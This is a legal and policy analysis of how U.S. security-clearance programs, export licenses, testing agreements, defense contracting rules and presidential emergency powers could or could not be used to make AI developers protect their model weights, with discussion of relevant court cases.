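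The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI had not received an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration approved a wider release in early July.

This fairly describes how two leading companies released models that summer, but it is less accurate as a statement of law. No statute requires approval before a release, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework or made clear which models it covers. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, who criticized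 the approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

Even if the critics are right, the known cases concern when a developer may release a model and who may use it. A secret framework could include rules for guarding weights without outsiders knowing. But a developer can have a valuable model for months before seeking approval to release it, and a thief could take the weights during that time.

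### Copying the duties into another license

Commerce could use export licenses to protect model weights, and it could borrow license conditions from the NISP. A license might require a security officer, an insider-threat program and annual inspections. BIS would enforce these duties with fines, prosecutions or the loss of the license. DCSA would have no authority over the company, which would not get a facility clearance or access to classified information.

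To impose the program's duties through a license, BIS would have to rewrite them to cover model weights and the people who can access them, because a developer with no cleared staff and no classified material could comply with much of the existing NISP rule without changing anything. BIS would also need someone to vet those people, since a license condition would not make the developer's staff eligible for personnel clearances.

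Duties written into a license would be less stable than those in the NISP. A cleared company's obligations last as long as it has classified information, whereas Commerce imposed and withdrew its license requirement on Anthropic within 18 days. License conditions also have to fit the law behind each license, so a developer could face strict rules because it has a foreign employee or investor, while a competitor with equally valuable weights faces none.

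A developer with American staff and investors can currently train a very powerful model on private land without a federal license for the training itself. Congress could require one and set security standards for the weights directly. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The free speech problem would be most serious for a developer that wanted to publish its weights. Requiring a company to secure weights it already keeps secret would restrict much less speech.

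## Could a grant, testing agreement or unclassified contract carry the duties?

A grant, testing agreement or unclassified contract can bring a developer into the NISP if the work requires classified information, because the directive's definition of an agreement covers all three. Otherwise, the developer is bound only by security terms that the agency has authority to set and the developer accepts. Model testing is the most likely reason a developer that sells nothing to the government would need a facility clearance. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act is the most promising measure for protecting model weights, and it covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, whether classified or not.

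### Grants

A federal grant supports work with a public purpose, while a contract buys something for the government. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The 1993 order covers grantees, so a laboratory that needs classified information for a grant-funded project must get a clearance, as a contractor would.

Grants matter more to universities, startups and nonprofits than to the largest AI developers, which rely on investors and customers. In August 2025, for example, the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build open models for scientists. The institute publishes its models' weights, so a grant condition requiring it to guard them would defeat the purpose of the grant.

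President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the White House budget office 30 days to look for grant programs that could fund work on using advanced AI to detect software vulnerabilities. A frontier developer could apply for such a grant, but the order sets no security conditions for recipients.

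An agency needs authority from Congress to attach conditions to a grant, and the recipient must have clear notice of those conditions before taking the money. The Supreme Court set out the notice requirement in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), a case about grants to states, and has since applied it to private recipients.

The Court added a limit for speech in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held, six to two, that the condition violated the First Amendment. The government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

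If an agency gave a developer $5 million to build a tool that finds flaws in hospital software, it could probably require the developer to secure the tool and any hospital data. It would have much more trouble requiring background checks on everyone who can copy the weights of the developer's unrelated chatbot. To challenge the checks, the developer would do better to argue that Congress never authorized them than to rely on the 2013 case, because a background check is not speech. That case would matter more if the agency instead barred the developer from publishing weights trained with the developer's own money, though courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

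Agencies do attach security duties to unclassified research. A January 2021 presidential memorandum directed them to require a research security program at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. These programs cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Their requirements are much less demanding than the NISP's, and a developer that objects to them can turn down the grant.

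### Cooperative research agreements

Section 117.2(a)(4) of the NISP rule mentions cooperative research and development agreements by name, but the rule covers them only where they involve classified information. Signing one is therefore not enough to bring a developer into the program.

For example, a national laboratory might give a developer time on a supercomputer to train a model for designing batteries. If the developer's staff see only public chemistry data, they need no clearances. If the laboratory also offers the results of classified weapons simulations, the company and the staff who use them need clearances first. The Energy Department would then oversee the developer's handling of any Restricted Data.

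The ordinary secrecy terms of these agreements mostly protect the company. Under the federal law that authorizes the agreements, a laboratory may not disclose trade secrets it gets from its partner, and it can keep joint results confidential for up to five years. A developer that shares its weights with a laboratory can expect the laboratory to keep them secret, but that law does not require the developer to protect its own copy.

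The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes many technical standards, used such agreements in 2024 to enroll members in its AI safety consortium. The more than 200 members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Joining did not require a facility clearance.

### The government's model-testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests advanced models for national security risks. It had research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

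The new agreements cover evaluations before release and "targeted research", according to NIST's announcement, reposted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

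Testing can take place in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that this is planned for all three companies' models, while The Decoder reports that the agreements allow it.

Evaluators can have good reasons to test a model in secret. Testing whether a model can break into a particular kind of military radio may require classified details of the radio. A list of the questions that worry nuclear weapons designers most could itself help someone build a weapon.

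A classified test does not necessarily give the developer any classified information. Government staff can write the questions, run the model and read the answers without anyone from the company present. In that case, the developer has supplied a product for inspection, and the NISP does not apply to the developer.

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so evaluators working on one cannot log in to the developer's usual service. They need a copy of the model inside the network or on a cloud approved for classified work. As with any model on a classified network, the controls there protect only that copy, not the developer's original.

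### When company staff need to see the tests

The position changes if the developer needs classified details to do its part. For example, CAISI might find that a model can defeat a safeguard on a weapons system, and the developer's engineers might need to see the successful attack to train the model not to repeat it.

Officials may be able to avoid the problem by writing an unclassified version. Anthropic says the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs that its technical staff were allowed to use. The staff used the list to build a filter for nuclear questions. An agency can also brief a few people individually, outside the program.

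If neither option is enough, the testing agreement becomes a classified contract under the NISP rule, even though the government is not buying anything. The process would then run as follows.

1. **The Commerce Department arranges oversight.** Commerce is not one of the five cognizant security agencies. Under section 2004.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it must have an agreement with the Defense Department before it releases classified information to a company.
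2. **Commerce sponsors the developer.** CAISI would have to explain why the developer needs access. The formal request might come from a purchasing office, because the directive assigns the contracting agency's role to offices with broad authority over acquisitions, and CAISI's main job is testing.
3. **DCSA clears the company.** The developer signs DD Form 441 and goes through the usual vetting, although DCSA can limit the clearance to this one agreement.
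4. **The government clears the engineers.** Only those who will see the material need personnel clearances.
5. **The engineers see the material.** They would do so on government premises or at another approved site, unless the developer has its own approved facilities.

If the National Security Agency (NSA) shared the information instead, it would not need the agreement in the first step, because it is part of the Defense Department. The Treasury would be in the same position as Commerce. For nuclear weapons information, the Energy Department would handle the clearance, and the developer would follow that department's procedures.

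A developer with 3,000 employees might put six engineers on the testing team. Once DCSA has cleared the company, the program's duties cover the classified test questions, scoring methods and results, and any notes the engineers make from them. The insider-threat program covers the six engineers and the cleared managers. Another 50 researchers may be able to copy the weights, but they don't need clearances unless they also work on the tests.

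A classified finding about a model does not make its weights classified, because the weights still fail the ownership condition. If CAISI classifies the fact that a model can disable a certain satellite, the weights remain unclassified, even though someone who stole them could probably rediscover that fact by querying the model.

This result is uncomfortable because the government could require a locked safe for a two-page report on what a model can do while the model itself is stored on commercial servers.

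The engineers could not safely use the classified questions and answers as training data, because the new weights might contain classified information. They would be safer describing the problem in general terms, writing their own unclassified examples, and having an official check that the examples reveal no classified information.

Cleared engineers would also have to be careful about what they publish. Developers usually publish a report on a new model's dangerous abilities. An engineer who has seen a classified result can't include it in the report, and may find it hard to describe the company's own tests of the same ability without seeming to confirm what the government found.

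### The June 2026 executive order

The order of June 2 made classified testing a larger part of federal policy. Section 3 gave several agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.

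The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers, and the framework was still unpublished in October. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Anyone who receives a classified assessment will need a clearance, and the 30-day window is far too short to get one. The developer would have to rely on staff who are already cleared or start the clearance process long before it had a model to test. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the classified process and to consider allowing for the 30 days in their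 release schedules.

The order also makes the government's early access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. In context, these mainly protect the developer's model while officials are using it. A developer that hands over an unreleased model reasonably wants to know who in the government can copy it. The phrase could be mistaken for a NISP-style duty, but it doesn't require the developer to take matching precautions, although a framework could include them.

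Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, doesn't mention security standards for weights, so it neither authorizes nor forbids them. The order's opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries as one of its policies, but no later section requires developers to protect their weights.

A developer could still promise, in a testing agreement with the agencies, to run an insider-threat program around its weights and let inspectors check it. That promise could be binding, depending on how the two sides wrote it. The duty would come from the agreement rather than the NISP, and DCSA would have no role unless the parties gave it one. Testing is voluntary, as it is under the White House Accord that leading developers signed in September 2026, so a developer could refuse the terms or leave. CAISI could respond by ending the tests, but the government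 would then know less about the model.

After Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, though, developers may see refusal as riskier than it looks on paper.

### Three sets of rules for unclassified defense contracts

The Pentagon has more bargaining power when it is a paying customer. Three sets of rules concern companies that do unclassified work for it.

| Rules | Arrangements covered | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
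|---|---|---|---|
| Section 847 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act: foreign ownership | Defense contracts and subcontracts; commercial ones only if a senior official finds a security risk | More than $5 million | Proposed in May; final version expected by the end of the year |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Defense contracts and subcontracts where the company handles certain unclassified government information | Level depends on the information's sensitivity | Self-assessments in force; outside assessments suspended since July |
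| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act: AI security | Contracts and other agreements to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the Pentagon acquires | None in the act | Enacted in December 2025; depends on a framework and contract rules still to come |

### Section 847 and foreign owners

Section 847 is the law behind the foreign-ownership rule that the Defense Department proposed in May 2026 for many unclassified contracts. Congress passed it in 2019, and the department first scheduled the rule for completion in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington expected a final version later that year.

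Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), a contracting officer may not award, extend or modify a covered contract unless the company has "eligible" status in DCSA's database. If the department finds a foreign-ownership risk that the company can reduce, the company must agree to a plan at award and carry it out within 90 days. Subcontractors with more than $5 million of the work need eligible status too.

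The test for a company without a clearance is whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct its management in a way that may endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes". A developer might meet this test if an overseas fund could block its major decisions, and the department could then insist that the fund have no access to the model's weights.

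The department departs from the rest of the NISP by arguing that the risk comes from who owns the company and not necessarily from what the company sells. This is close to the argument for protecting a developer's weights wherever they are, but the department applies it only to foreign owners. The proposal would do nothing about an employee who steals weights for money or a poorly guarded data center.

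The exemption for commercial products and services would also exclude many AI purchases from the proposed rule. In May the department had not yet named the senior official who can override the exemption, and its cost estimate assumed that the rule would cover no purely commercial awards. The proposal amends the department's ordinary purchasing rules, which do not automatically apply to the prototype agreements it often makes with technology companies, including OpenAI's 2025 award.

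Even with those gaps, the department estimates the rule could affect 37,740 companies, counting bidders and subcontractors. That is about three times the number of cleared facilities DCSA oversees now.

### CMMC and government information

CMMC is the Pentagon's system for checking that contractors follow its existing cybersecurity rules. According to the Department of War, the level a company must reach depends on the government information it handles. Level 1 covers federal contract information. It has 15 requirements, and the company assesses itself every year. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements from a NIST standard. At present a company can meet Level 2 by assessing itself every three years and affirming its compliance every year in between.

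The department began phasing in CMMC on November 10, 2025. A second phase, due a year later, would have required outside assessments for many contracts, but the department suspended it on July 13, 2026, and set up a task force to reform the program. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that officials must remove the requirements for outside assessments from current contracts and solicitations. Contractors must still meet the underlying standard and report cyber incidents.

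The suspension was popular with contractors. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the suspension. Critics had complained mainly about the cost to small businesses. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

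A developer could meet every CMMC requirement and still leave its commercial weights exposed. CMMC protects controlled unclassified information, which the government creates or possesses, or a company creates or possesses for the government. The federal regulation defining that term expressly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency and was not created or held for one. That exclusion covers weights trained for the general market.

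If a contract for a model version trained for the Pentagon places that version's weights in a controlled category, such as technical information with a military use, the developer has to protect them under the NIST standard. The developer may then decide that securing its whole research network is easier than separating one model from the rest. That would also improve the security of its commercial weights, but the contract would not require the developer to protect those.

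### Section 1513 and the security of AI systems

Section 1513 explicitly mentions model weights. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

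The act defines the covered technology as an AI system that the department acquires, along with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training data and details of the algorithms. The framework must cover theft, tampering, supply-chain risks and continuous monitoring. Its strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command and classified work.

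Of the rules for unclassified contracts, this one comes closest to NISP-level security for a commercial model. It also covers any "contract or other agreement" with the department, so it would apply to prototype agreements.

Its effect depends on the meaning of "acquired". If the Pentagon buys a subscription to a model that runs on the developer's servers, the better reading is that the model's weights are covered, even if they also serve the public. Government purchasing law uses "acquisition" for services as well as goods, and the act covers companies that store or host AI for the department. The developer would then have to secure the weights that a foreign spy would want to steal. But the developer could argue that the department has acquired a service and not the system behind it, in which case the standards would protect only copies that the department takes for itself.

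The act gives the department wide discretion to do less. Requirements must be narrowly tailored where practicable, and the secretary must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. The passage on insider threats mentions the department's own workforce, not the developer's. The department could still choose to include vetting of a developer's engineers in the framework, because the list of topics is not exhaustive and the act requires protection against theft.

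The framework has no completion deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to come into effect. The department owed Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted in July that the date had passed. The department does not appear to have published the framework by late 2026. The framework is supposed to build on existing systems such as CMMC where feasible, so the suspension of CMMC's outside assessments may delay it further.

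Section 1513 would also apply only to the Pentagon's suppliers. Anthropic, which the department has been removing from its systems, could fall outside the rules, while a competitor with a less capable model and a small defense agreement would have to follow them.

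## Could the President extend the program to companies with no federal agreement?

The President could amend the 1993 order so that more companies can receive classified information, including companies with no contract, license or grant. But an executive order probably could not force an AI developer that wants no classified information to guard its own model weights. The President would need authority from Congress for that, and no current law clearly provides it. The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets officials demand reports on a company's security and inspect its premises, but it does not clearly let them set security standards.

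### The powers behind the 1993 order

The National Archives text of Executive Order 12829 cites the Constitution and names four statutes:

- The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls nuclear weapons information and access to it.
- The National Security Act of 1947 organized the military and intelligence agencies. Since 1994 it has also directed the President to set procedures for access to classified information.
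- The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires agencies to accept one another's clearances.
- The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs groups that advise the government, so it supports only the program's advisory committee.

None of these laws gives the President general power over private companies' unclassified technology. As commander in chief and head of the executive branch, the President has constitutional authority to decide who sees the government's secrets and what they must promise first. Only companies that want access have to accept those conditions.

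### New recipients and unwilling companies

President Obama's 2015 amendment lets the Department of Homeland Security clear companies to receive classified information if they have agreements with its critical infrastructure program, even if they sell nothing to the government. A President could extend similar access to AI developers, for example by telling an agency to give them classified warnings about foreign hackers. The developers would have to protect the warnings, but their model weights would remain unclassified, and any developer could decline to take part.

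Executive orders mainly direct federal officials, so ordering a developer to protect weights it made with its own money is a different use of power. The President could tell DCSA to inspect the developer, but the inspectors would need a legal right to enter the building, and the developer would not have signed an agreement giving them one.

A President might instead delete the ownership condition from the classification order, so that officials could classify privately owned model weights. But that would not give them power over a company that had never agreed to protect classified information. The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act can restrict private information because Congress passed them. The Supreme Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If a classification order prevented a developer from selling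 its model, the developer might therefore be entitled to compensation.

### Greene v. McElroy

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the early industrial clearance program, even though the program covered only work on military secrets. William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1951, the company had signed a security agreement for a classified Navy project. Like today's DD Form 441, the agreement required "a system of security controls".

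A military board revoked Greene's clearances in December 1951 because of his alleged associations with Communists in the 1940s. He blamed his former wife's friendships, and an appeal board restored his access. In April 1953 the Navy Secretary overrode that decision without a hearing and told Greene's employer to keep him away from Navy secrets. The company had no other work for him and dismissed him. He had earned $18,000 a year, and later earned $4,700 as an architectural draftsman.

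Greene later got a hearing, but the board relied on confidential reports he never saw, from informants he could not question. The government argued that the President had inherent authority to protect military secrets. It also conceded that no statute explicitly authorized the industrial security program.

The Court ruled for Greene without deciding how far the President's power went. It held that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away a person's job through a procedure that didn't let him confront and cross-examine witnesses. General laws about the armed forces were not enough, and neither was Congress's decision to fund part of the program. The justices accepted that the department could run a clearance program that included those protections.

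President Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which explicitly authorized a clearance program for industry. A worker facing the loss of a clearance would normally get written reasons and a hearing, and could cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants. The 1993 order amended Eisenhower's order but kept most of it in force.

Eisenhower could fix the problem by executive order because the program controlled access to government secrets. A President would not have that justification for vetting an AI developer's engineers before they could open the company's own files.

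In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the exclusion of Rachel Brawner, a cook at a private cafeteria inside a Navy weapons plant. In the same decision, the Court described Greene as an employee of a private contractor "on private property". The government has much more freedom to decide who enters its own bases than who works in a company's data center.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

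The best precedent for a President claiming broad power over security is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and a drinking problem. He then lost his job, which required a clearance.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. The Court explained that the President's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and exists even without a grant from Congress. It said courts should be reluctant to second-guess such decisions unless Congress provides otherwise.

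The Egan decision gives the government strong grounds for refusing to show classified test results to an AI engineer. It offers little support for barring that engineer from their employer's unclassified model weights, because Egan was a government employee seeking access to the government's own secrets.

### Youngstown and private industry

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman argued that the military could not do without steel. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure.

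Seven decades later, Judge Joan Larsen of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit quoted the central rule of the steel seizure case in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), writing that presidential authority "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Truman had no statute authorizing the seizure, and the majority held that the commander in chief's power did not extend to taking over private mills to keep them running.

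An order to secure model weights would be less drastic than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, because the developer would keep its property and its profits. However, Justice Black, writing for the majority, also objected that Truman's order set policy for private companies as a statute would. A general set of security rules for AI developers would have the same problem.

Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has influenced later courts more. He considered presidential power strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. An order on weight security would probably fall in the uncertain category, because Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden one. But when lawmakers wanted foreign-ownership checks to cover unclassified defense contracts, they passed section 847, and a court could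 take that as evidence that wider coverage needs legislation.

### The contractor vaccine mandate

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for government purchasing. In September 2021 President Biden used it to order agencies to put COVID-19 safety terms into federal contracts. The terms required vaccination for most employees who worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did.

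In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States*, Grant (2022) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors was probably unlawful. In her reading, the President can tell purchasing officials how to use the powers Congress gave them but cannot tell them to exceed those powers. The court kept the order blocking the mandate but found the order's nationwide scope too broad.

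Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President's Authority* quotes the court's conclusion that agencies' authority to set contract terms did not show that Congress had granted a general power to require vaccination. The Sixth Circuit called the mandate's scope "stunning", since federal contractors employ about 20 percent of the nation's workforce. According to Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023), that court held the Act does not authorize a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient". The Fifth Circuit also ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in April 2023 but vacated that ruling after Biden ended the mandate.

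These rulings would not necessarily prevent a contract clause on AI security. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from LawAI, describes a more lenient test that other courts have used, which requires only a "reasonably close nexus" between an order and economical, efficient purchasing. LawAI thinks safety conditions in AI-related contracts would probably pass this test. A clause protecting the weights of a model the government is buying is clearly related to the purchase, but a requirement to vet every employee who shares an office with the project team would be more like the vaccine mandate.

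The Procurement Act covers the terms on which the government buys things, so it gives the President no direct power over a developer that sells the government nothing. LawAI suggests that the government could instead bar its contractors from dealing with companies that reject the conditions. The large cloud companies that host many AI developers are federal contractors, so a developer with poor security might have nowhere to run its models. LawAI expects such a rule to hold up in court, but that seems optimistic after the vaccine rulings, especially in the circuits that issued them.

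### The argument for broader presidential power

A President's lawyers could argue that the theft of an advanced model would give a hostile state a weapon, and that the commander in chief can act to stop it without waiting for Congress. They could cite *Egan* for the principle that security powers can exist without a statute, and point out that *Greene* left the President's inherent power undecided. They could also cite the War Department's formal program during the Second World War to get people engaged in spying and sabotage discharged from war plants.

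The best precedent for treating Congress's silence as consent to an extension would be *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

For a permanent program, the argument against presidential power is stronger. The wartime plants made weapons for the government, while a commercial developer may be making a chatbot for the public. Presidents had settled foreign claims for well over a century before 1981, but they have no similar record of setting security rules for private commercial property. Truman lost even though steel was essential to an ongoing war. The risk that model weights will be stolen has lasted for years, which gives Congress time to legislate. The President would have a better claim during an actual attack, and for an order lasting days.

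A legally weak order might still work if a developer prefers to comply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth only needed his threat to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) observes that oversight of advanced AI increasingly occurs through existing powers and informal coordination.

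President Trump's written policy relies on cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026, directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. That work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

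### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. The Act's definition of national defense now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a court could well accept that guarding AI models counts as national defense. It is harder to say whether any of the Act's powers would let the President extend the program to companies with no federal agreement.

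Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. His aim was to get access to Claude on the Pentagon's terms, not to secure the weights. But Rozenshtein's analysis of the threat helps show what the Act could do for security.

Title I lets the President require a company to fill government orders before others. A priority order could include security terms for the government's copy of a model, but it would not give the government control over the developer's other copies.

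The same title lets the President require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, which could create the federal agreement that a developer lacks. If the President ordered a developer to run its model on a classified network, and its staff needed classified information for the work, the program's duties would apply. The commercial weights would remain unclassified.

Even that much is doubtful. Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and a developer could argue that it offers no classified service. The Defense Department describes DD Form 441 as voluntary, so the government might also have trouble forcing the developer to sign it.

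Title I's allocation power is broader. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary for national defense. LawAI describes a plan to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements. Those requirements could include guarding model weights and screening the people who can copy them. A developer that needs new chips every year would find it hard to refuse such conditions.

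LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, though the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to limit exports of masks and gloves. To control the general civilian distribution of a material such as chips, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market.

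Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear language from Congress before the executive branch claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein expects a demand under the Act to become harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from the Georgetown University research center CSET, former military appeals judge James Baker also rejects the popular view that the Act is a vehicle to "nationalize" industry.

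### Reports and inspections

Biden's October 2023 order on AI used section 705, the Act's information-gathering power, to require reports from companies developing powerful models, whether or not they had federal contracts. The companies had to identify who owned and possessed the model weights and describe the measures protecting them. Commerce started collecting reports by late January 2024, and Trump rescinded the order a year later.

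A future President could demand such reports again. Section 705 also allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises. They could learn that a developer lets 500 people copy its weights, but the section does not expressly authorize them to order the developer to cut that number to 50. A person who willfully refuses to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

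Legal writers disagree about how far section 705 extends. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) argues that Congress meant it to help find weak points in defense supply chains, and that compelled disclosure of a model fits none of the Act's powers. LawAI considers the main public arguments against Biden's reporting rule legally dubious, but acknowledges that continuing reports were unusual; earlier surveys had described an industry at one point in time. In October 1992, less than three months before he created the NISP, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on their owners and workers.

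Questions about locks, access logs and staff numbers are easier to defend than a demand for the model itself. They resemble the industry surveys that agencies have long used this power to conduct.

Section 708, also in Title VII, can protect companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. Competing developers could use it to adopt common rules for guarding model weights, but it does not require anyone to join.

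The Act's main powers also need regular renewal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text of a stopgap bill, moves their expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Title I and section 705 will lapse unless Congress extends them again, but section 708 is permanent.

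### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or foreign national. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. State-sponsored theft of model weights could meet that test.

The foreign connection also limits what the President can demand. An order could stop a developer from selling subscriptions overseas until it passed a security evaluation, as LawAI suggests, or perhaps from taking foreign investment. Most large developers want foreign customers, so restricting overseas sales would give the government considerable leverage. But IEEPA does not clearly apply to an American company that keeps its model weights in the United States and lets only American employees handle them. A foreign spy's interest in the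 weights does not by itself create a transaction the President can regulate.

IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights are information, and LawAI considers the question unsettled. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs in early 2026, which suggests the justices will not read IEEPA's general terms as broadly as a President might want.

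The Communications Act of 1934 offers even less support for extending the program. In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) lets the President close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could help with navigation beyond five miles. Under a very broad reading, these devices could include a data center's computers. The President might then be able to shut the data center, but the section does not mention vetting staff or inspecting a company's security every year. LawAI reports that no President has used section 606(c).

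The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* lists the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among existing powers the White House could use on AI. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for compulsory government review of models. They were writing about testing models before release, but a permanent security program would stretch both laws in much the same way.

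### What a statute would need

Congress has imposed security duties on private organizations without federal contracts before. Under a 2002 law, laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. These duties apply regardless of who funds the research.

A law for AI developers could use the same approach. It would have to replace each part of the NISP that now depends on classified information or the company's consent.

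| Element | What the NISP relies on | What Congress would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | A need for classified information | A test based on the company's models, and an official to apply it |
| Protected assets | An official's decision to classify information | A definition covering weights and any training code or methods that need protection |
| Inspection | The company's contracts and security agreement | A right of entry, its limits, and an agency with enough inspectors |
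| Vetting | Eligibility for access to classified information | Power to check people who can copy the weights, with standards and appeals |
| Penalties | Loss of the clearance and classified work | Fines, court orders and possibly criminal charges |

Congress would find it hard to define a covered company. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less. A test based on dangerous capabilities is closer to the risk, but officials would have to examine a model before they knew whether the law applied to it. Congress would also have to decide whether the duties cover a cloud company that stores another company's model weights.

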